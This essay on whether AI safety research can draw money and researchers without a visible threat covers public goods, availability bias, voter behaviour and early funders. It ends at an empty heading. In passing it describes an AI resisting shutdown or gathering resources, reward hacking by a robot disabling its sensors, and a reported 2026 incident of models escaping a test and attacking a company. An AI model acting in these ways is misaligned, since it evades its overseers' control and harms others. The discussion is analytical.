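# Whether AI safety research can attract money and people without an obvious near-term threat

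## The question and the terms it turns on

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially highly capable ones. The harm might come from people misusing a system, for example to help make a weapon, or from a system pursuing goals its makers never intended. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was writing about machines slipping out of control in 1949, long before any machine could do so. For most of the time since then, nobody could point to an AI system that had done serious damage, so anyone who wanted money or colleagues for this research had to rely on argument. The question is whether argument is enough, or whether a field like this stays short of money and people until something goes visibly wrong.

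The size of the field depends on how it is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on algorithmic bias counts as well as work on human extinction. They also show that many researchers and organisations in practice use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risk from future systems.

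The choice of definition changes the numbers a good deal. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and found 2,182. The rate of growth also depends on the definition. Silva's narrow category more than quadrupled its share of accepted papers in two years, from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors think the field neglects, uses a looser count from an overlapping set of conferences, in which safety's share grew by a third in three years, from about 9% in 2022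 to 12% in 2025.

### Abstract and applied work

Abstract safety research deals with systems or failures that do not yet exist, so nobody can test it directly on a current product. The standard example is the argument from instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an AI system plans far ahead towards a goal, having resources and staying switched on will probably help it, whatever the goal is. Even a system with a harmless-sounding goal would then have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, which could bring it into conflict with people. In 2014 there was no system on which to check whether this argument was right.

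Applied safety research deals with systems in use now. In red-teaming, for instance, researchers pose as malicious users and try to get a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They can count how often the attack succeeds, change the model and try again.

Some people would exclude abstract work from AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. They point out that this view excludes theory like Bostrom's, which does not use engineering methods. A funder who held this view could spend generously on AI safety and give abstract work nothing.

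The border between abstract and applied work also moves. For example, researchers can already study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do, using a method Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe called sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject in which the model does better than an ordinary supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries a technique for getting good behaviour from the model, and the expert grades the result. This is a real experiment, but whether its result carries over to subjects where no expert exists remains an abstract question. Some of the growth in applied work therefore comes from old abstract concerns that researchers have found a way to test.

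### Who can pay

Money for AI safety research can come from four sources: patrons, governments, universities and frontier labs. A patron is a private donor or foundation that pays for research without expecting a return or waiting for public demand. One convinced patron can start a field alone, but can also stop funding it. Governments have far more money, but they answer to voters and have many other priorities. Universities mostly provide salaried posts and researchers' time, and they judge people by the standards of existing disciplines, which suits work that produces publishable results. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, also pay salaries, and they control the models that outsiders would like to study. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a map of about 115 organisations in and around the field, also includes policy institutes and training programmes, but these have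 to raise their money from others.

Whether or not the danger is visible, all four payers have a reason to let someone else pay, because the benefits are public goods or close to it. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and people who did not pay cannot be excluded. National defence is the textbook case. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be another, and a published safety method comes close, since a rival lab can read the paper.

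*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, argues that companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. So if AI safety research is short of money, the lack of a visible threat may not be the reason. Even if everybody could see the danger, each potential funder would still be tempted to hold back.

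Not all safety research is a public good, though. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This can make harmful output less likely, and it also makes a chatbot that people want to use. The company that pays for the research therefore gets much of the benefit, and would probably pay for it even if nobody were worried about the dangers of AI.

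### Three questions in one

"Can AI safety attract resources without a visible threat?" runs together three questions with possibly different answers.

Can the field get any resources at all? This is a low bar, and a single determined patron would clear it.

Whether AI safety research can attract enough money and people depends on what counts as enough. One could compare spending with the size of the risk, with spending on making AI more capable, or with the number of good projects that go unfunded. People who use different standards can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the field has enough.

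Totals for the whole field don't show whether AI safety research can get resources for abstract work, because applied work can grow while theory does not. In Silva's count, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) accounts for 761 papers, red-teaming for 422 and alignment training for 398, together 72% of the safety papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents and about as abstract as the field gets, accounts for 37. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a similar count at three machine learning conferences, lists 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations.

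Those ratios probably make theory look scarcer than it is. Researchers publish a good deal of it outside conferences, on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and machine learning conference reviewers tend to favor experiments. The counts measure what conferences accept, and only indirectly what funders pay for.

### Noticing a danger

Threat salience is how vividly and widely people notice a danger, not how large the danger is. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which concern about a problem jumps and then fades as people learn what the solutions would cost. Salience can therefore fall even if the problem has not shrunk. DeLeo and colleagues also observe that new diseases tend to become known slowly, as case numbers build up, so a danger can grow for some time before most people have heard of it.

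A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a danger up the public agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as examples. Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, is fairly strict:

- the event is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals that harm could come;
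- the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have a lasting effect. Many disasters bring a burst of coverage and little else. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings, where attention seldom leads to new policy because the issue is divisive and rival camps use the moment to promote their own account of the problem. They add that many of the policies that do follow a disaster simply send more money to existing institutions. Money for research may therefore be one of the easier things to get after a shock, but it may go to established institutions.

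A warning shot is a real but limited AI failure that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Some people instead define the term by its effect. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts with a definition that counts an event only if it makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. More than half of those who had been sceptical must change their minds. One commenter objects that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about worse pandemics. A bigger problem is that this definition makes "warning shots change minds" true by definition, so no historical evidence could count against it. It is better to define the term by the failure and treat the effect on funding as an open question.

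Alarm can also rise without any failure. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Warning shot* uses a separate term, "warning sign", for anything that increases concern, including an unusually persuasive book. A field could therefore benefit from public fear even if no visible harm has occurred.

By late 2026 the threat was no longer only hypothetical. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes apparently smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

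### Four causes that arrived together

Silva counts 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. At least four things grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and each of them could have produced this increase, so we can't conclude from the counts alone that people were responding to a threat they could see coming.

One possible explanation for the growth is alarm. More people, including some in government, came to think that advanced AI might be dangerous, and in November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. If alarm drove the growth, we would expect it to jump after frightening events, new money to come from funders who had ignored the subject, and much of the work to address what frightens people most.

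Before capable chat models existed, much of safety research had no system to study. Once they were available, a doctoral student could attack a model, examine its internals, measure the results and write a paper. This would have enlarged the field even if nobody had become more afraid, and experimental work would have grown far more than theory.

The rising value of AI companies also made founders, early employees and investors rich, and some of them had worried about AI risk for years. Funding for safety research can grow this way without anyone changing their mind. It would then depend more on company valuations than on events, and it could go to abstract work if the donors liked it.

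The last is commercial need. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow most instructions, refuse a few, and not embarrass anybody, so it has a reason to hire people for work much like safety research. Most of this work is done inside the labs, on faults that customers would notice.

In Silva's count, 28 papers (1.3%) cover four subjects close to the public fears about AI: scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, and control, meaning methods for containing a model that might be working against its users. This suggests that working systems and commercial need shaped the mix of topics more than alarm did, but the evidence is weak. Silva gave each paper one primary topic, so a red-teaming paper about bioweapons might be counted under red-teaming. Alarm may also bring people into the field who then work on whatever they can publish. And the count ends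 in 2025, before the incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere.

The four causes are also linked. Working systems are a large part of what alarmed people, and commercial success made the fortunes. Even good data on totals after 2022 will not separate the causes. It is more useful to look at what the field could raise before November 2022, when all four were much weaker, and at who paid for which kind of work afterwards. Other fields that prepared for rare disasters are also useful comparisons, since most of them had no booming industry to produce rich donors.

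### Four views

Some people think abstract safety research will be short of money and researchers until harm is visible, because neither voters nor companies will pay much to prevent something they have never seen. Others think it can attract both without visible harm, because a few convinced patrons and a supply of interested researchers are enough to build a field. A third group thinks the research should wait until the problems are concrete, arguing that work on systems nobody has built is mostly guesswork. Critics such as Silva argue that speculative risks already get too many resources, to the detriment of people AI harms now.

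These answers address both whether the research lacks money and people, which is a matter of fact, and whether it should wait or get less, which is a matter of priorities. Someone could accept that serious money arrives only after harm and also think that it should.

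## The case that abstract safety research goes short until harm is visible

People who hold this view mostly think that AI safety research is worth paying for. Their claim is that almost everyone who could pay has a reason not to. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives several of these reasons for existential risks in general, meaning risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did some of the earliest abstract safety research, adds reasons from psychology. Put together, the argument goes like this:

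1. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.
2. No customer wants to buy it.
3. People judge a danger by the examples they remember, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe.
4. Academic careers reward quick, testable results.
5. Politicians get no credit for disasters that did not happen.

So abstract safety research will go short until something visibly goes wrong.

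The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A visible disaster would give people an example to remember and might make voters care, but each country would still be tempted to let the others pay for the research, and doctoral students would have no more time to finish their degrees.

### What one country gets back

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by an amount worth $10 billion to people now alive. The world as a whole should fund it. But if everyone benefits equally, a country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, receives only $0.4 billion of the benefit. A government that counts only its own citizens would therefore decline to pay the $1 billion.

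Every country except India and China has less than 10% of the world's people and would lose by paying alone. India and China would each gain by paying alone, but would gain more if the other paid. If all countries split the bill by population, a country with 4% of the world's people would pay $40 million for a benefit of $400 million. The difficulty is getting countries to agree, and stopping any of them from dropping out once the others have paid, rather than the price.

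Bostrom thinks existential risk is a worse public-good problem than most, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. They would pay enormous sums for a little more safety, but they have no way to pay us. Suppose the programme costs $20 billion and is worth $10 billion to people alive now and another $990 billion to future generations. The country's share for its living citizens is still only $0.4 billion. Even a world government would turn the programme down if it counted only the benefit to people alive now, as Bostrom expects it would.

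This reasoning predicts some funding, though too little. A country with 4% of the world's people will pay on its own for any research that returns more than $25 to the world for each dollar spent, since 4% of $25 is $1. It will turn down research that returns $2 or $20. In a neglected field, the first few projects may well return more than $25 per dollar, so a selfish government should fund those and then stop much too early. Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a policy report from the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, also makes the milder claim that individual nations "will tend to underinvest".

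The 4% also depends on how one divides the benefit. If we measure the benefit by what people would pay for safety, rich countries get a larger share. A country with a quarter of the world's income might count $2.5 billion of the $10 billion as its own, and would then fund the whole programme.

Bostrom acknowledges that a single country can deal with some risks. Any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence that protected everyone, whereas stopping an arms race may require every state to take part. AI safety research is somewhere between the two. One country can pay for a safety method but can't make labs in other countries use it, so it can expect less benefit from its spending.

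### Nobody to sell it to

A company that studies how AI systems might fail in fifteen years has nothing to sell in the meantime. Hibbard (2015) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that much less effort was going into the problem than into internet security. Internet security has customers, such as banks that lose money to hackers every year. A bank will pay for a product that reduces those losses, and can check the next year whether it worked. Someone who buys a chatbot gets no benefit from its maker's research on a far more capable successor, and can't tell whether the research is any good.

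For strictly abstract work, then, we should expect almost no money from sales. The argument implies near-zero funding only from this source, and this part of it doesn't apply to research that improves a present product, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Judging by memory

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The same habit affects how people judge risks. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely tracked how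 often newspapers reported each cause of death.

Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate human extinction because nobody has ever experienced it. Floods are the closest comparison. He describes research showing that people on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and that they treat the worst flood they remember as roughly the worst that can happen. Dams and levees can make this worse because they stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The rare large flood is then so destructive that average yearly damage goes up.

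This is good evidence that people neglect dangers they have not seen, but much weaker evidence that visible harm will fix the problem. If people prepare only for floods no larger than the ones they remember, they could also prepare only for AI incidents no worse than the ones they remember. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026, the natural lesson was to contain tests better. Someone could learn that lesson and still see no reason to fund a theory of what goals much more capable systems would have.

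People also pay more for protection against a specific danger than a general one. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which business students planning a trip to Bangkok said what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay $17.19 on average to cover the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights both ways, and a third only $7.44 for the entire trip, even though that cover included both flights. Abstract safety research is like the cover for the entire trip, because it addresses whole classes of failure, most of which nobody can picture.

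Availability alone doesn't tell us whether people will worry too little or too much about AI, because the examples that come to mind don't have to be real. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in a review of biases that bear on AI safety, agree that people may underestimate a catastrophe with no precedent, but add that a film about killer robots or a run of alarming headlines can push their estimates up. Films about killer robots were common before capable AI systems existed. They may even have hurt the field by making the subject embarrassing for serious people to discuss.

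### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky's later essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), is mainly about embarrassment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke in. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students reported it 75% of the time when they were alone and 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

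The usual explanation is that people do not want to look panicky, so they stay calm while checking how the others react. Since everyone does this, everyone concludes that there is no emergency. A fire alarm ends this, even though, as Yudkowsky points out, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm too, so nobody will look foolish for going.

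Yudkowsky then argues that nothing will ever serve this purpose for AGI, because experts are bad at foreseeing breakthroughs, even their own. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He inferred that the panel had no real model behind its confidence about the longer term.

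People can also disagree about what a particular achievement shows. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, one could conclude that AI was advancing or that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks the second was mostly right. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on the essay, notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near. AI systems have now passed all of these marks without general agreement that AGI was imminent. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that some advances could act like canaries in a coal mine, but a reply on the EA Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that such warnings help only if they come well before AGI.

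If Yudkowsky is right, it is too hopeful to expect the shortage to end once harm is visible. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his essay's conclusion that people who don't act without an alarm will, in the average case, not act until it is essentially over.

The essay's claim that people will not agree on a sign that AGI is near has held up well. Its other claim, that people will not act without an agreed sign, rests mostly on the smoke experiment. In that experiment, someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups, and most people who were alone reported it. These results are a reason to expect a slow start with few people, but a field can begin with few people. One reader commented under the essay that they had been waiting for warning signs and would now stop waiting, so argument persuaded at least one person without an agreed sign.

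People may also be able to make concern about AI respectable without a disaster. Another reader suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because schools drill them to, so training might prepare researchers to respond to less obvious signs. In May 2023, without a disaster to prompt them, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of several leading labs signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, a researcher who worried about extinction could at least point to famous people who said the same.

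### What a university can reward

A doctoral student has perhaps five years to produce publishable work, and a young academic has little longer to earn a permanent post. For both, a problem about systems that don't exist is a poor bet, because there is no experiment to run and no agreed way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Bostrom observes that the biggest existential risks don't suit "plug-and-play" research methods and that they cut across disciplines.

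Universities pay pure mathematicians and philosophers to do work that nobody expects to test, however, so the claim that academia rewards only quick, testable results is too strong. Those fields have settled standards for judging work, such as whether a proof is valid, while abstract safety research lacked a discipline that knew how to judge it. Bostrom's own version of the point is closer to this. He worries that if more money became available, too much of it would go to minor risks that an established discipline could study with familiar methods, while machine superintelligence and other larger risks went unfunded.

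More money may therefore not solve the problem. After a frightening incident, a government could give existing departments a large research budget and get mostly the research they already knew how to do. Interpretability has a large lead over agent foundations in Silva's count, which is roughly what we would expect if Bostrom's worry were correct. But the count would look similar if interpretability were simply the more promising subject.

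### No votes for prevention

Politicians have their own reason to avoid spending on prevention. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls prevention "a silent and thankless activity", because everyone can see what it cost and nobody can see the disaster it stopped. People also judge precautions differently once they know the outcome. In an experiment based on a real court case, researchers asked people whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood if it became blocked. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precaution was necessary. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city was legally negligent. Most of the first group would have thought a mayor who hired the watcher was wasting money, and they would not have changed their minds because the flood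 would have been prevented.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether real voters behave like this. They combined data from more than 3,000 American counties on votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed when spending there changed. They controlled for the county's fixed characteristics, national swings in each election, disaster damage, and the party's previous result in the county.

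When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra outlay of about $6.7 million saved about $49.4 million, or a little over $7 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total return at about $15 per dollar. This is an average over past projects, and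 the next project would probably return less because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first.

The study supports the public-good step better than the claim that voters ignore dangers they can't see. Hurricanes and floods are highly visible, yet voters did not reward preparing for them. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief spent on shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters were also not simply favoring recent spending, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

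Healy and Malhotra's study also casts doubt on the idea that harm leads to preparation. Counties that suffered more damage got more relief, but they did not get significantly more preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra suggest that only a disaster as prominent as Hurricane Katrina in 2005 can change this, and perhaps not for long. The year after Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although experts had been warning about the state's levees well before the storm. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named them as the top concern, a steep fall, although the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

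Later research disputes the finding about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. This need not contradict the election results, since people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. But if legislators have misread their voters, correcting them could lead them to fund prevention without a disaster. Healy and Malhotra also found weak evidence that voters reward preparedness. In the late 1990s the federal government gave 57 communities grants for local preparedness projects with a lot of public involvement, and the president's party did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere, though they warn that other differences between the counties could explain the result.

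Even on the more pessimistic reading, electoral incentives do little to stop a government from funding research. Healy and Malhotra estimate that it took about $27,000 of disaster relief to win one extra vote. If voters rewarded safety research at the same rate, a $100 million programme would win about 3,700 votes out of 100 million, too few for a president to notice. Voters' indifference can explain why a government doesn't spend tens of billions of dollars on prevention, but officials who think the research matters are still fairly free to spend $100 million on it.

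### A payer who does not need permission

Most of these obstacles disappear if the payer is a patron. A patron who cares about everybody's safety counts the whole $10 billion in the example above, rather than the $0.4 billion, and can count future generations as well. Patrons also have no voters to please and nothing to sell. They can pay researchers' salaries outside universities, which removes part of the career problem, but a young mathematician may still worry about whether a university would hire them afterwards.

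Availability and the missing alarm are harder to escape, because they affect patrons too. Most rich people presumably find an unprecedented catastrophe as hard to imagine as anyone else does. But a small field doesn't need most rich people. Even if the bias affected 99 potential donors out of 100, which would ruin a campaign that depended on a majority of voters, the field would still have more than enough money if the hundredth donor were rich and stubborn. A patron can also decide alone, and in the smoke experiment only the students who were alone usually acted.

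Bostrom thinks a major catastrophe short of extinction might give the cause a boost, though he calls this the worst possible way to concentrate people's minds and does not claim it is the only way to bring in resources. He also expects that as the world gets richer, one actor will be able to undertake more projects alone. The argument is therefore strongest for sums that only governments can pay and for safety measures that every country has to adopt. It is weakest for abstract research, which is cheap. Twenty-five theorists at $200,000 each cost $5 million a year.

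## The case that it can attract money and people without a visible threat

People who think AI safety research can grow without a visible threat count on four groups: a few convinced donors, researchers who find the problems interesting, researchers who turn distant worries into experiments on existing systems, and companies that can't sell an unreliable product. All four have brought in money or people, though mostly for some kinds of research and hardly at all for others.

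### A donor who multiplies

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, was making AI a major priority. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky did not think the risks applied to the AI systems of the day. He saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years there would be "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were so large that a small chance of reducing the risk was worth paying for.

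This example of that reasoning uses invented numbers, except for the 10% chance that transformative AI arrives. Suppose its arrival would carry a 5% chance of an accident that kills everyone, and a $100 million research programme would remove one hundredth of that danger. The programme would lower the chance of extinction by 10% × 5% × 1%, or 1 in 20,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 400,000 lives saved in expectation, at $250 each. The calculation doesn't require any AI system to have already caused harm.

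The 1% is the least certain number. If research done that early removes only a hundred-thousandth of the danger, each life costs $250,000 and the donor would do more good buying malaria nets. Karnofsky says this had been his biggest reservation, because he gave a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change too much for early technical work to be relevant. He changed his mind partly because researchers described specific problems they could start on, and partly because methods would have less time to change if transformative AI came within 20 years.

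Unlike a voter or a company, Open Philanthropy looked for causes that other funders neglected, because the best projects in an empty field are often still unfunded. The lack of visible harm discouraged others from funding AI safety, which made it more attractive to Karnofsky. He also did not want more public alarm, because he thought the media had already exaggerated the danger and worried that more coverage would bring premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the subject. At that point he was shorter of projects and senior staff time than of money, and saw few grants that the foundation could make quickly.

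The obvious weakness is that this depended on very few people. Karnofsky knew of no private funder on a similar scale apart from Elon Musk. He adds in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the foundation deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

Those people also knew each other. A background page by Open Philanthropy mentions conversations in 2011 with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI who later helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, that institute then helped persuade Karnofsky. He worried about being in an echo chamber, so he looked for critics. He asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 did. He found fewer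 strong sceptics among them than he expected, but a few prominent people he suspected were highly sceptical declined, so the sample probably favoured his view.

### The cleaning robot

The best-known attempt to turn long-term worries into present research came out the same year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discuss accidents: harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

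- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot can't ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from a few answers that stray sweet wrappers are rubbish and stray phones are not.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
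- **Robustness to distributional shift:** a robot that learned its job in an office may do something dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is a long-term concern that researchers could already study in a simpler form in 2016. Karnofsky describes the long-term version, in which a very capable system takes control of the sensor that records its reward, sets it to the maximum, and avoids shutdown so that nobody can set it back. Nobody could build such a system in 2016, but a robot that switches off its vision has much the same fault, and a doctoral student could reproduce that fault in a simple simulation and try to fix it.

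The problems are also harder than they look, which is partly why they make good research topics. A robot could be discouraged from causing side effects by a penalty for any difference between the room now and the room when it started, but it would then have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" isn't always safe, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may drop it on someone.

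Amodei and colleagues deliberately set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They write that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They describe MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own. Olah (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog.

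Conn's *Transcript* (2016) records a conversation between Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei did not reject the long-term worry. He said that the same faults in a system more powerful than people could lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. He disagreed about tactics, and wanted problems he could test so that he could find out which part of a worry was real, change something, and test again.

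This approach dealt with the career obstacle directly. Amodei thought sceptics such as Oren Etzioni had mostly objected that the subject was too vague. He thought the new paper described problems in such a way that "you can actually sit down and write a paper". Etzioni told a journalist that these were the right people asking the right questions. Even MIRI called the agenda very promising. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reports that some of the problems were already going into its software for testing AI systems. Ten weeks after publication, Amodei said a number of people had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

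He was judging the reception of his own paper, and the paper wasn't independent of the donors. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Karnofsky says four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute while he worked on it. So donors who already cared about the long term helped pay for the argument that persuaded people who didn't.

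Some harm from AI was already visible when the paper succeeded. Amodei told Baum that he became interested in safety partly because he had watched speech recognisers fail on unfamiliar accents, and because Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Any AI researcher could recognise these as real failures, though they were not catastrophes. The paper's success is therefore good evidence that safety research can attract people without a disaster, but weaker evidence that it could do so if AI systems never visibly went wrong.

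A tidy example can also leave out parts of a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and finds aspects that the original definitions don't adequately cover.

### A bridge from computer algebra

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay wanted to address superintelligence while still giving programmers something to work on. They write that few areas of academic research have time horizons as long and uncertain as those of AI safety. Physicists have spent nearly a century on quantum gravity, but no disaster follows if they need another. With AI, a breakthrough in capabilities might come before anyone knows how to make the systems safe.

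Sarma and Hay start from Oracle AI, a proposed superintelligent system that only answers questions. They find its closest existing counterpart in computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which solve equations and work out integrals. These programs are fast, but they have known design flaws and don't normally prove that an answer is right. Theorem provers, another kind of software, check each step of an argument from stated axioms. Using them is so laborious that engineers mostly do so for critical software and computer chips, where a mistake would be very expensive. Sarma and Hay propose combining the two kinds of software so that mathematicians could get quick answers they could trust. In the long run, the same tools might verify parts of an advanced AI system, or remove flaws that such a system could exploit to mislead its users.

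They concede that looking for existing research that happens to fit does not cover the full problem, because superintelligence raises issues with no counterpart in current work. For example, a superintelligent oracle might talk its users into giving it more power, and a proof that the integrals it computes are correct would not prevent that. *Concrete Problems* has the same limit. Both approaches select long-term problems whose solutions somebody can already use or test, and these may not be the most dangerous ones.

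### Problems people enjoy

Quantum gravity is also a good example of a field sustained by curiosity, since physicists have worked on it for a century without a threat to motivate them. Some safety problems are similarly interesting, and well-defined ones can attract many people. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new ways to make a model forget part of what it has learned, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). Forgetting is useful for removing dangerous knowledge and for complying with privacy law, though we can't tell how many of the teams cared about either.

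But quantum gravity was funded through an established discipline, and Karnofsky thought that the fields of AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive to think about long-term risks. He noticed that many strong academics had applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme, but since it offered money, their applications don't show that interest alone was enough to attract them.

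Interest may also draw people to the wrong topics. Amodei hoped that good results would attract researchers and that some would move elsewhere when a topic got too crowded. Baum was less optimistic because, in his experience, researchers don't always go where the need is greatest, and too many work on whatever is popular. He also remembered raising social questions with fellow engineers, who listened politely and told him to get back to work. Hardly any of them objected to the subject, but they thought it was somebody else's job.

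### Two pies

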